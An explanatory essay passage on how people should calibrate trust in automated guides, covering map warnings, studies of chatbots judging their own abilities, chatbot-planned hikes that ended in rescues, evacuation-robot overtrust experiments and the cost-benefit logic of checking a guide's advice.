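Lin and colleagues propose a similar prompt for drivers. Navigation software usually moves a car's estimated position onto the nearest road to correct for satellite errors. In three incidents, people drove along railway tracks beside a road, and the software had probably shown them on the road. When the satellite position keeps differing slightly from the map, the device could ask the driver to look outside and confirm that the car is on a road.

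At Radio Tower Peak, the skiers already had the missing information. A notice worded as a question to the whole group, such as "Can anyone see slopes steeper than 30 degrees above you?", might have prompted one of them to speak. That is a guess, but such a notice would at least address the problem in the group as well as the problem with the map.

### General disclaimers

Most map providers rely on a general warning instead. Gaia GPS tells users that all slope-angle maps fail to show very small terrain features, and onX reminds them that they are responsible for their own preparation. These warnings are true, but they apply equally to every slope, so a skier who takes one seriously will trust the map a little less everywhere, including where it is accurate. She won't learn which slopes to doubt, so her trust will lack what Lee and See call resolution. Lin and colleagues describe blanket warnings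 as ineffective, though they rely on established design guidance and did not test the claim.

An experiment by Ventura and colleagues suggests that even a fairly specific warning does little if people read it beforehand. They asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of skin lesions. One group received only basic information about the system. Others also saw examples of the AI's confident predictions, its unconfident ones, or both. A final group saw both kinds and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's answer.

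The group that knew about this weakness trusted the individual predictions slightly more than the group with the least information (73 compared with 67 on a 100-point scale). Perhaps the admission made the system seem honest. How closely trust matched the AI's actual performance differed clearly between the two groups on only three of the six performance measures. People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

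Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how closely trust matched the AI's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. Some of that difference comes from how the measure is calculated, because the AI's accuracy varied between the sets. For trust ratings alone, the figures were much closer, at 6.4% and 5.4%.

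The participants were at home and had nothing at stake. Every group also saw a reliability score beside each photograph, so the experiment did not test whether a notice at the moment of decision would help. It is still evidence against stating the limitations only on a welcome screen.

### Whether a chatbot can judge its own limits

Unlike a map provider, which can look up where its data are sparse, a chatbot has no list of the gaps in its knowledge. Hikers who plan with one may ask it whether it is sure, but the answer is useful only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right.

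In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them try. Every model overestimated its success. Most still did better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve, so their estimates had some discrimination but poor calibration. Newer and larger models were not generally better, although successive versions of Anthropic's Claude improved.

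In another experiment, models were offered nine jobs one after another and could accept or decline each, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon cut back to accepting about half, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. The models that earned more did so mainly by declining more jobs, and became only slightly better at picking the right ones. A chatbot that has seen its own errors may likewise become more cautious about every route without getting better at recognising the bad ones.

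Planning a tour takes many steps, and the results for multi-step tasks were less encouraging. On long programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have since been replaced, and programming differs from route-finding, so a current chatbot could be better or worse at judging its own advice on a mountain.

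Ordinary software can record which sources the chatbot opened for an answer, so designers don't have to depend on the model's self-assessment. The software can print the result under the answer, for example "Map: checked. Today's avalanche bulletin: not opened." This line doesn't prove that the chatbot understood the map, but it reveals the failure that Hartmann and Smith describe, in which a chatbot recommends a route without considering current conditions.

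### The same route on two screens

Suppose a route planner sends a ski tourer across a bowl in the invented Karsk Valley. This screen hides the gaps:

> LOW-ANGLE ROUTE. 4 km, 1 h 40 min. Maximum steepness 29°. Wind: calm. Tap to start.

The figure of 29 degrees looks exact. The label ignores the slopes above the route, and the wind is "calm" because the gauge has frozen. The same planner could show this:

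> North Bowl, 4 km, about 1 h 40 min.
> Slopes steeper than 30° lie above you from km 2 to km 3, and an avalanche there could reach you. Today's avalanche bulletin has not loaded.
> The steepest part of the route measures 29° on a 10-metre grid, so it could be 33° or more. Measure it before you cross.
> There has been no wind reading from Karsk Ridge since 2 am.

The longer version takes more time to read, and if a planner printed four caveats on every route, people would soon learn to skip them. The planner should mention a gap in its knowledge only when the gap could change the decision. If it showed the steepest part of the route as 12 degrees, an error of 4 degrees would still leave the slope far below 30, and the planner could omit the line about the grid.

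## Checking automated advice before a trip

A route planner can show the gaps in its data beside the route, but a chatbot's answer may not reveal any, so travellers who use a chatbot to plan have to check for gaps before leaving home. Recent rescues show which gaps caused trouble and how much of the trouble came from the travellers' own decisions.

### The night on Mount Shasta

Mount Shasta is a 4,322-metre volcano in northern California with no marked trail to its summit. At the end of August 2026, three 20-year-old novices attempted it by the Clear Creek route, which the U.S. Forest Service considers the easiest on the mountain. According to FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways*, they had planned the climb with AI, YouTube and a smartphone app. They later told a sheriff's deputy that they had relied heavily on Gemini for the route and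 for what to pack. The Forest Service and the sheriff's office reconstructed the trip:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Saturday 29 August, 8 pm | The three reach the springs where they camp, at about 2,560 metres |
| Sunday, 3 am | They leave camp with food and water for eight hours |
| Noon | The recommended time to turn back passes |
| 1 pm | At 3,350 metres they debate turning back, then continue |
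| 3 pm | At 3,900 metres one group of climbers advises them to turn back and another encourages them to go on |
| 7 pm | They reach the summit |
| 8 pm | On the way down, they call the sheriff's dispatchers for directions |
| Midnight | They stop at about 3,350 metres in Mud Creek Canyon, far off their route |
| Monday, 9:30 am | Climbing rangers reach them |
| Monday, 6:30 pm | They arrive back at the trailhead |

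The phone they were navigating with had died. One of them, who had kept his headlamp packed to save its battery, fell in the dark and injured his knee. A highway patrol helicopter tried to lift them out on Monday, but strong winds stopped it, so they walked down with the rangers.

The noon rule is meant to leave climbers, and rescuers if needed, enough daylight for the descent. The plan fit the rule, since an eight-hour climb from a 3 am start would have put the party on the summit at 11 am. At a steady pace they would have passed 3,350 metres at about 6:30 am. They reached that altitude at 1 pm, more than six hours late, so they knew by then that the estimate was badly wrong for them.

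### Gemini's error and the climbers' choices

Gemini's clearest error was about supplies. CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta* quotes the sheriff's statement, which blames the chatbot for advising "far less food and water than their group required". The climbers told rangers that it had also recommended simple carbohydrates over fats, because fats take too long to digest. That may suit a short, hard effort, but fat holds more than twice as much energy per gram as carbohydrate, which is an advantage on a long day. The three were away from camp for 36 hours with enough supplies for eight hours.

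It is unclear whether the eight-hour estimate came from Gemini or from the climbers, and whether they ever asked about a turnaround time. The climbers themselves decided to go on at 1 pm, and again at 3 pm, when they had conflicting advice and were not feeling well. They had no backup when the phone failed. Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, told Jefferson Public Radio that the AI's advice "wasn't terrible information" and that the group had "poor mountain sense".

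The timeline supports him. If they had turned back at noon, the short rations would only have left them hungry for an afternoon. Even with twice the food, a 7 pm summit would have left them descending an unfamiliar mountain in the dark without navigation. Reaching the summit so late made a difficult night likely, and Gemini's error made it worse.

The chatbot may still have influenced the climbers' choices. Meyers thinks AI can make inexperienced hikers too confident, and the climbers said they had relied on it too much "rather than our own critical thinking". They said this afterwards, and people have a reason to blame a device, as Lin and colleagues noted of drivers. But their account fits a kind of over-trust that testing the advice for accuracy would not reveal. Even if most of it is sound, a plan can fail if users assume the advice covers everything they need to know.

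### Other chatbot-planned trips

In April 2025, two hikers used ChatGPT and Google Maps to plan a hike up Unnecessary Mountain, near Vancouver, and ran into snow while wearing flat-soled sneakers. According to Landymore, in *AI Chatbots Are Putting Clueless Hikers in Danger*, rescuers asked for their boot sizes and carried up boots and ski poles. Guidebook author Stephen Hui said hikers can generally reach the summits in that region only from July to October. He had tried ChatGPT and found its directions decent for popular trails but weak for obscure ones.

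Golazo reports that in 2025 ChatGPT recommended an old hunting path to two German tourists. The path, across ravines in the Allgäu Alps on the border of Germany and Austria, no longer existed. The tourists could not get down over the rough ground, one had a panic attack, and a helicopter picked them up.

The third case is more ambiguous. On 3 October 2026 a 16-year-old set out alone for Crown Mountain, also near Vancouver. He meant to climb a gully called the Crown Couloir but mistakenly turned onto the Widowmaker Arete, a rock ridge that usually requires ropes. He climbed until he could go neither up nor down, then stayed on a ledge and phoned for help. Popular Science wrote that he had relied on "an AI-generated route". According to Infobae's *Un adolescente planeó su excursión con un chatbot* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, he planned the route with help from Anthropic's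 chatbot Claude, as well as Google Maps, AllTrails and other tools. According to Haro's *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame* (2026), he spent three days planning the route with Google Maps and AllTrails and used Claude mostly to decide what to pack.

The 16-year-old had packed well, and he called the wrong turn his own mistake. Infobae's *Un adolescente de 16 años usó IA para planear una excursión* (2026) reports that Claude suggested the gully. If it did, that route was hard, but he got trapped on a different one. He had no way to tell the couloir from the ridge beside it on unmarked ground. Paul Markey of North Shore Rescue, the volunteer team that brought him down, argues that AI can gather text from the internet but cannot distinguish a hiking trail from a technical climb.

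In each case the traveller had a fluent plan but lacked a fact about the ground: the snow on it, whether the path was still there, or which of two neighbouring lines was the right one. A fluent answer doesn't show that such a fact is missing. Brent Calkin, who leads the Lions Bay rescue team, found that ChatGPT answered much better when he gave it a "good input". But a novice who doesn't know that snow can last into summer won't mention the month or ask about boots. The Narwhal describes an experiment by French and Italian researchers in which having access to an AI nearly ended people's willingness to suspend judgement. It also made them more confident, although the researchers had deliberately made the AI's information wrong.

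### Whether AI is causing more rescues

The available counts do not show that chatbots have increased the number of people who need rescue in the mountains. While reported AI use among Grand Teton's visitors rose from zero to 26%, Wyoming's search and rescue calls stood at 312 for 2026, compared with 466 in 2025 and 377 in 2024. Mount Shasta averages about a dozen rescues a year, and 2026 looks like a normal year there, according to Mother Jones (2026), which republished the High Country News report.

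The Wyoming figure for 2026 covers only part of the year. The article mentions the Crown Mountain rescue, so the figure probably covers at least nine months. At an even rate of calls, the full-year total would be about 420 if the figure covers nine months, or about 340 if it covers eleven. Either would be below the 2025 total and not far from the 2024 total.

These numbers are too coarse to rule out an effect, though. Wyoming's total rose by 24% from 2024 to 2025, and a change that large could hide many rescues linked to chatbot advice. Shasta averages 12 rescues a year, but chance alone would move the yearly total between about 6 and 19, so two extra rescues a year would not be noticeable. The Grand Teton figure covers only one park and any kind of travel information, which could include restaurant recommendations.

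Lions Bay Search and Rescue usually gets four or five calls in July, but it had already received ten when its search manager, Maria Masiar, spoke to The Narwhal late in the month. She attributed some to dehydration and others to slips and falls. One party had planned its trip with Google Maps. At North Shore Rescue, calls related to Google Maps have stayed fairly consistent.

Rescue stories that mention a chatbot cannot show whether chatbots do harm, because some rescued people will have used one even if chatbots do no harm. If Shasta's climbers used AI as often as Grand Teton's visitors say they do, about three of the dozen parties rescued in a year would have used it by coincidence. Meyers knows of one, but the true number could be higher because rescuers may not ask and climbers may not mention it.

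Press coverage also focuses on the newest tool. Reports of the Crown Mountain rescue led with Claude, although the teenager had used at least two other tools. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a database of harm involving AI. It lists the rescue of the two Lithuanian hikers in the Tatra Mountains under the title *AI Route Guidance Leads Tourists into Danger in Polish Tatra Mountains*. Software classified the rescue as an "AI incident" because a press article reported that the hikers had followed AI advice. A rising total in the database could mean either more accidents or more reporters asking about chatbots.

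The same accidents happened before chatbots existed. In November 2020 three hikers reached Shasta's summit at 2:30 pm, ran short of daylight on the way down and googled a faster route, according to KOBI's *3 hikers rescued from Mount Shasta*. They lost one another and spent the night out. In August 2025 the sheriff's office counted six calls from the mountain's east side in a couple of weeks, according to CBS News. Rescuers on Crown Mountain went out three times in three days in March 2015, according to NEWS1130's *Crews rescue two climbers stranded on Crown Mountain* (2015). Global News' *1 dead after fall off cliff on Crown Mountain* describes another accident there, in which two experienced hikers strayed off-route on the Widowmaker and one died.

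No one records the trips on which a chatbot helped or talked someone out of going. The three Shasta climbers might have done no research at all without Gemini. Meyers sees plenty of people who do none, and he gave these climbers credit for trying.

Better evidence would take two simple surveys. Rescue teams would ask every party which tools it had planned with, and rangers would ask hikers at the trailhead the same question. If 26% of hikers and 40% of rescued people had used a chatbot, users would need rescue nearly twice as often as other hikers (40/26 ÷ 60/74 ≈ 1.9). This comparison could still mislead if novices both use chatbots more and get into trouble more, so the surveys would also have to record experience.

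### What to check before leaving

Chatbots' answers need checking whether or not chatbots raise the number of rescues. The checklist below combines the advice of rangers and rescuers with the facts that were missing in these cases, but no one has tested whether a checklist prevents accidents.

| Item | What to find out | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Do people normally do this route in this month? | A guidebook or the land agency's website |
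| Snow | What lies on the highest part now, and what equipment does it call for? | The avalanche centre, the local rescue team, or someone who was there this week |
| Closures | Are the road, the trailhead and the path open, and is camping allowed? | The land agency's current notices |
| Turnaround time | How long do parties like this one take, and when must they head down? | The ranger station or a local mountaineering club |
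| Water and food | Where is there water now, and how much must each person carry? | The ranger station |

Season and snow need separate checks because the snowpack can be abnormal for the month. In early May 2026, two trail runners set out on a one-day run of the Howe Sound Crest Trail, which passes over Unnecessary Mountain. Spring had arrived in Vancouver, but Lions Bay Search and Rescue's *LBSAR Resonds to The Lions Callout* (2026) describes metres of snow along the whole route and advises hiking boots, crampons and ice axes.

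Closures change too often for a chatbot to report them reliably unless it has just looked them up. One ski-season advisory from the Mount Shasta Avalanche Center lists only two of the mountain's five main trailheads as reachable by car. In 2026 a woman camped in a prohibited area on Shasta and told rangers that ChatGPT had said she could.

The traveller can set a turnaround time by subtracting the descent time, plus an hour or two for mistakes, from nightfall. The group should agree on the turnaround time at home, because by 1 pm on a mountain people have put in ten hours of effort and want to justify it. Checkpoints also help. Had the Shasta party written down "3,350 metres by 6:30 am", they could have seen by then that the plan was failing.

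Food and water should last through the longest likely day and an unplanned night outdoors. The Forest Service advises Shasta climbers to take enough for "a long day or two" and clothing for an unexpected night. It also recommends a paper map as a backup for the phone.

The Crown Mountain case suggests also checking a guidebook or asking a local climber what lies next to the route that could be mistaken for it. Markey recommends AllTrails, CalTopo and Gaia GPS over chatbots. These apps show the line of a route, but their map data has the gaps described earlier, and the teenager had used AllTrails too.

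A chatbot can still help with preparation. A user can give it the date, the starting time and the party's experience, ask which sources it opened and how old they are, and have it draft questions for the ranger station.

### When two sources disagree

When sources disagree, the right response depends on the item. For snow, closures and water, the source with the most recent dated observation should take precedence, even if another is more detailed. A forum post from someone who climbed the route on Wednesday is good evidence, unlike a chatbot's undated summary of a two-year-old post.

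When time estimates differ, the plan should use the longer one. In July 2026 Lions Bay rescuers helped hikers who had planned an 18-kilometre section of the Howe Sound Crest Trail with Google Maps, which estimated 5 hours and 13 minutes. The route can take 8 to 14 hours. Google told The Narwhal that it designs walking navigation for streets and bases its times on standard walking speeds. A party leaving at 9 am would expect to finish soon after 2 pm by the app's estimate, but between 5 pm and 11 pm by the longer one. If the longer estimate runs past dark, the party needs an earlier start or a shorter route.

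If the sources disagree about whether a path exists or needs a rope, averaging them makes no sense. The traveller should ask someone who has been there, and choose another route if nobody can confirm it. The traveller will sometimes miss a good day out, but that is a small loss compared with being stranded overnight on a ledge.

An error should also lower trust in other advice that depends on the same missing information. If a chatbot missed the snow, it will probably also miss a washed-out bridge or a dry spring, though it may well give the summit's height correctly.

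Agreement between a chatbot and a trail app can also be misleading. If the chatbot's answer comes from the app's description, the two will match but count as only one source. Calling the ranger station is a better check, because the rangers have been on the mountain.

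## Deciding whether to follow a guide during an emergency

People in a smoky corridor or lost on a mountain at dusk may have only seconds or minutes to decide whether to follow a guide. Most of the experimental evidence comes from evacuation robots, and the results conflict. In a real building, people followed a robot they had just seen fail, but when the emergency was shown on a computer screen, many abandoned it.

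### The mock fire at Georgia Tech

For the study *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, Paul Robinette and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them what it was about. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and for some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

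In the conference room, the volunteers filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in by had exit signs.

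*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants in its main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it guide them badly only minutes before. With only 13 people in that half, the true share who would refuse to follow a robot that had failed them could plausibly be as high as one in five. It is almost certainly not half, because 13 people in a row would then follow only about once in 8,000 tries.

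The other 16 volunteers took part in exploratory runs with worse failures. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. According to Computerworld, the five people who saw this still followed it when the alarm sounded. In another run, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Two people squeezed past the furniture, and most of the group did not leave through the door they had come in by, which was safe.

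Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, 2 waited beside it for further instructions and 3 left by the marked exit. The team later reported that 40 people followed or waited, one more than he did. On either count, everyone who used the marked exit was in an exploratory run.

### Why people followed the robot

The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure", which people are more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. But time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because people also defer to robots when they have plenty of time. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes another team's experiment in which a robot waited outside a locked dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in anyway.

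A simpler explanation is that people did not see an alternative. In the survey after the mock fire, many participants said they had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost entirely at the robot. If so, they never chose to trust the robot over the sign, because they did not know they had a choice. Of those asked, 81% agreed that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that participants inferred this afterwards from having followed it.

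Most participants had noticed the robot's earlier mistake, so forgetfulness doesn't explain the result. Some may have thought that getting lost on the way to a meeting room had no bearing on whether the robot knew the fire exits. Others thought the smoke was part of the experiment, or saw and smelled it but did not think they were in immediate danger.

Following the robot may also have been sensible. Gizmodo points out that people could reasonably have assumed it was programmed to choose the best exit, for example because the fire was near the entrance. The smoke was in the hallway they had come through, so the robot was pointing away from the only visible sign of fire. Following it in the dark-room run is harder to justify, but that run had so few participants that it shows only that some people will do it.

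These explanations call for different remedies. If people did not see the exit sign, a brighter sign might help. If they saw the sign but assumed the robot knew better, they would need to learn what the robot knew about the fire.

### The same failure on a screen

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked online participants to find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. A good robot went straight to the exit, while a bad one either took a long detour or stopped in a corner.

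The first experiment had 106 participants, who could earn a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and disappeared after 90. The second had 129, who were asked to act as they would in a real emergency and told that they would "survive" only if they got out in time. The last two rows of the table cover only people who had used the robot in the first maze.

| | Bonus version | Emergency version |
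|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot for the first maze | 85% | 70% |
| Chose it again after good guidance | 83% | 97% |
| Chose it again after bad guidance | 70% | about 50% |

A single failure cut use of the robot by about half in the simulated emergency. In the bonus version, the difference in use after good and bad guidance could have been due to chance, although the share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by about half in both versions. Some people who kept using a robot they distrusted thought it was better than no help.

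People were about as likely to abandon a robot that reached the exit late as one that never reached it. In pilot tests, participants had trouble noticing that a robot had failed. Some followed one for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was.

An obvious weakness of the online experiment is that the participants were probably safe at home. At least 13 of the roughly 30 people who stayed with a bad robot in the emergency version gave curiosity as a reason, and few people in a burning building would follow a robot for that reason.

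The mock fire was an attempt to recreate a simulation. In the simulation, a robot led people to a meeting room, an emergency began, and the robot asked whether they wanted its help to get out. Far fewer people accepted when the robot had taken a roundabout route to the room than when it had taken the direct one. Events in the building were nearly the same, but the robot in the smoky hallway only pointed, whereas the on-screen question in the simulation made it clear that people could refuse.

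Physical presence may also matter. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books into the bin when a robot in the room asked them to, but not when it asked by video link. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) found in interviews that people who had worked with a physical robot based their trust on its presence and what they saw it do, while those in the virtual version based theirs on how reliable its alerts were. If this difference holds for evacuations, simulations will exaggerate how much an error reduces trust.

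### Crowds and newer experiments

When a crowd runs the other way, people can easily see an alternative to following the guide. Nayyar and Wagner tested this with 480 people in a simulated office in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*. In some versions, one robot led the way to an exit. In others, robots stood at the corners and each pointed towards the next. The table shows the share of people who followed the robots.

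| | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Leading robot, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Leading robot, earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Pointing robots, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Pointing robots, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

Without a crowd, the leading robot's earlier mistake lowered the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points, which could be due to chance in groups of 60. With a crowd, the same mistake lowered that share by 33 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. This fits the idea that a mistake matters more when people can see another way to go. But the crowd was also evidence about where the exit was, and the simulation can't separate the two effects.

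The results also show that people can trust robots too little. A team of pointing robots with information about a blocked exit would have persuaded almost nobody to turn away from the crowd.

In later physical experiments, most people again followed the robot. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which a smoke alarm surprised 112 people and a robot offered to lead them to a more distant and less familiar exit. About 95% followed it.

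*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes a group of 14 people whom a robot led individually to a room. An alarm went off four minutes after each person sat down to read, and the robot gestured towards the door. Twelve of the 14 followed it. The result shows that people readily follow an unfamiliar robot, but it doesn't show whether they would follow one that had failed, because this robot had made no mistake on the way to the room.

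Not every physical robot has drawn such a response. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, mentions a test by another team in which about 12% of evacuees followed the robot.

### What a safe experiment can show about real danger

Participants in a university study know that the university is responsible for their safety. They may therefore see a robot introduced by an experimenter as having some of the university's authority, and may follow it because they think the study requires it. A robot that approached a stranger in a shopping centre would have no such backing. Most of the Georgia Tech volunteers were also students, whereas many people in a real evacuation are older, have children with them or know the building well.

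Researchers can't remove these limits by making the danger real. Wagner explains that an unconvincing emergency produces doubtful data, but people could panic and get hurt in a convincing one, which ethics boards would not allow. News of a fake fire also spreads quickly on a campus, so researchers have only a few days to run such a study.

It is unclear whether real danger would make people trust a guide more or less. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger might increase over-trust, because people may shift responsibility to the machine. Wagner and colleagues similarly cite research in which people became passive in emergencies and accepted most instructions. But in the mock fire, people followed the robot whether or not they found the scene realistic. In the online mazes, fewer people chose the robot at the start of the emergency version than in the non-emergency version, and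 many of those who refused said they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine.

The mock fire is still good evidence that seeing a guide fail does not by itself make people look for another way out, though it doesn't reliably show how often people over-trust guides in real fires. The experiment measured only whether people followed the robot, so its results don't separate those who read the exit sign and chose the robot from those who never looked up. That difference matters because following a robot that has made a mistake can be reasonable if the person has taken a moment to check.

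### A lost hiker and a chatbot near Zagreb

Someone lost on a mountain usually has more time to think than someone in a fire. In November 2025, a person lost on Sljeme, a mountain above Zagreb, Croatia, asked a chatbot for help instead of calling 112, the European emergency number. According to the mountain rescue service, as reported by the Croatian news site tportal, the chatbot advised following a stream downhill, which led the person onto even less accessible ground. It never suggested calling 112. Rescuers soon found the person alive and unhurt.

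Following a stream down a mountain can lead to ravines and waterfalls, because water takes the steepest way down, and a tired person may not be able to climb back up. It seems logical because streams lead to valleys, and the rescuers said that people in a panic often look for the quickest solution that seems logical and available. They advise anyone who is lost to call 112, stay put, follow the rescuers' instructions and save the phone's battery.

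The account doesn't include the conversation, so it is unclear whether the person told the chatbot that they were lost, or how a different question would have changed the answer. Still, the person could have called a rescuer on the phone they were holding, and the call would have taken a few minutes. The person only had to think of the number, whereas the people in the mock fire had to notice a sign.

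### When a check is worth the time

A check is a precaution, so the cost-loss threshold applies to it. Suppose a hiker's app tells her to turn left at a fork, and she will lose 20 minutes if the route is wrong. Checking the signpost takes 1 minute and always reveals an error and the right way. Checking therefore saves time on average when *q*, the chance that the app is wrong, is above 1/20, or 5%.

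If a wrong turn means a 20-minute detour, and a one-minute check of a signpost would reveal any error, the check saves time on average only when the guide's chance of error is above 5%. At 10%, following the guide without checking loses an average of 2 minutes, so the check saves a minute. At 2%, the average loss is 24 seconds, so the check takes more time than it saves. If the signpost revealed only half the errors, the threshold would double to 10%. If a wrong turn led to a cliff instead of a detour, the threshold would be far below 5%.

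The same ratio applies to shorter times. For a person in a corridor, a six-second look around is worthwhile at the same 5% if a wrong turn would waste two minutes. The level of danger doesn't affect this comparison as long as every minute is equally dangerous, but it does when the next minute matters more than later ones, for example because smoke is about to fill the only stairwell.

The rule also shows how much a mistake by the guide should matter. Suppose that 1 evacuation robot in 20 is faulty. A faulty robot picks the wrong exit half the time and a sound one 1% of the time. Suppose too that 60% of faulty robots get lost on the way to a meeting room, compared with 5% of sound ones. These figures are invented, but they give a clear pattern:

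| What the person has seen | Chance that the robot is faulty | Chance that it picks the wrong exit | Worth a six-second check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 3.5% | No |
| It went straight to the room | 2% | 2% | No |
| It got lost on the way | 39% | 20% | Yes |

Even after getting lost, the robot is right four times out of five, so a person should look for another exit first and follow the robot if she finds none. Someone who sees a clear exit but follows the robot only because it is a robot is showing automation bias.

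In an emergency, nobody knows *q* precisely, but people can notice reasons to raise their estimate of it. The guide may have made a mistake earlier that day, or its advice may contradict what they can see, such as water across the road. It may also lack the data to support its advice, as when a chatbot has no map of the stream. In the fire test described earlier, one model sent the user the wrong way in a third of its runs, a rate far above any of these thresholds.

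Some checks take no extra time because people can do them while moving. A person walking towards the exit should look for signs and smoke on the way, whatever the chance that the guide is wrong. She can also set a limit in advance, such as turning back if there is no exit after two corners. The people who followed a lost robot for 15 minutes in the pilot tests had no such limit. A limit works only where people can turn back, which is one reason to be more hesitant to follow a route down a wet ravine than one along a corridor.

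### When to obey at once

An earthquake alert leaves no time to check it. Suppose a phone sounds ten seconds before the strong shaking arrives, and it takes four seconds to get under a table. That leaves six seconds, and looking up the earthquake online would take a minute.

Obeying an earthquake alert also takes little time. Suppose a false alert means spending one minute under a table. In a real earthquake, a person who stays standing has a 1% chance of an injury as bad as losing 100,000 minutes, or about ten weeks, and the table would prevent it. Ignoring a real alert is then as bad as losing 1,000 minutes on average, so taking cover is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real is above 0.1%. Taking cover immediately would be worthwhile even if nine out of ten alerts were false. It is better to judge the alerts afterwards, when people can find out whether the ground shook.

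The following table applies the same reasoning to other emergencies. The times are rough estimates, not measurements.

| What the guide advises | Quick check | Time | When to act without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take cover from an earthquake | None | None | Always |
| Leave the building because of fire | Look for smoke and exit signs on the way | None | Always start moving |
| Take one exit instead of another | Look for a second marked exit and see which way is clear | About 5 seconds | When only one way is passable |
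| Leave the area because of a flood or wildfire | Read who sent the alert and which area it names | Under a minute | When water, flames or smoke are already close |
| Walk out by a certain route when lost | Call the emergency number | A few minutes | When staying put is itself dangerous |

One reason to obey an evacuation order quickly is that people tend to underreact. Wagner notes that many people who hear a fire alarm assume it is false and do nothing. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York, people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. Walking down the stairs unnecessarily does much less harm than staying in a fire.

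Obeying an order to stay can do more harm. Wagner also recalls that during the 2001 attack on the same buildings, announcements told people to go back to their desks. Staying put can be right, as in a tornado or while a gunman is in the building, but people who do so should keep watching for signs that the danger is coming closer, because they may lose the chance to leave.

### Making the check quick

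Designers can make checking worthwhile more often by making it faster. If the hiker's check took 6 seconds instead of a minute, the chance of error above which checking is worthwhile would fall from 5% to 0.5%. An app could do this by naming the next landmark, for example "You will cross a wooden bridge in 200 metres. If there is no bridge, turn back." The hiker then checks the route as she walks and discovers a wrong turn after a few minutes instead of 20.

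A robot can try to earn people's trust by giving a reason for its directions. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found in a simulation that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot when the crowd was going another way. That helps when the robot is right, but a convincing explanation would do harm if the robot had the wrong map. Robinette and colleagues report that a robot regained trust in a virtual emergency by apologising at the right moment, but an apology doesn't show that anyone has repaired the robot. A reason helps people calibrate their trust only if they can check it on the spot.

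Wagner's design principles recommend that evacuation robots look and act like authority figures, with beacon lights and forceful gestures, and avoid long explanations and conversations that slow people down. But he also warns that people may follow a broken or lost robot into danger. Flashing lights attract attention to the robot, and in the mock fire they may have drawn attention away from the exit signs. A robot could instead point at the signs or switch on lights above every usable exit.

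A robot that detects its own fault should stop guiding people, switch off its lights, lower its arms and move out of the way. A warning label is unlikely to be enough, since five people at Georgia Tech followed a robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken. Wagner argues that it is better to have no evacuation robots than ones that may increase the risk. He recommends testing them every year, because a robot with an old map could lead people to an exit that no longer exists.

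Penn State's *CAREER* project aims to build robots that can recognise when someone trusts them too much and correct this with commands and explanations. It has $500,000 from the US National Science Foundation and runs until May 2027.

When someone tells a chatbot that they are lost or hurt outdoors, the first line of its answer should give the local emergency number and advise them to stay where they are if it is safe. The app could add the phone's coordinates for the person to read out, which would shorten the call. The chatbot should offer directions only after that, and only if it has a map to base them on.

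A robot in a smoky hallway could say just, "Front hall full of smoke, back stairs clear, 30 metres." A person standing at the conference room door could confirm the smoke in the front hall by turning her head.

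## Using automated forecasts in warning services and rescue teams

Unlike a lost hiker, forecasters and rescuers who use automated guides see several forecasts of the same danger, can check how earlier ones turned out, and must answer for their decisions. They can still rely on a guide too heavily or ignore a good one.

### The Swiss forecasters' day

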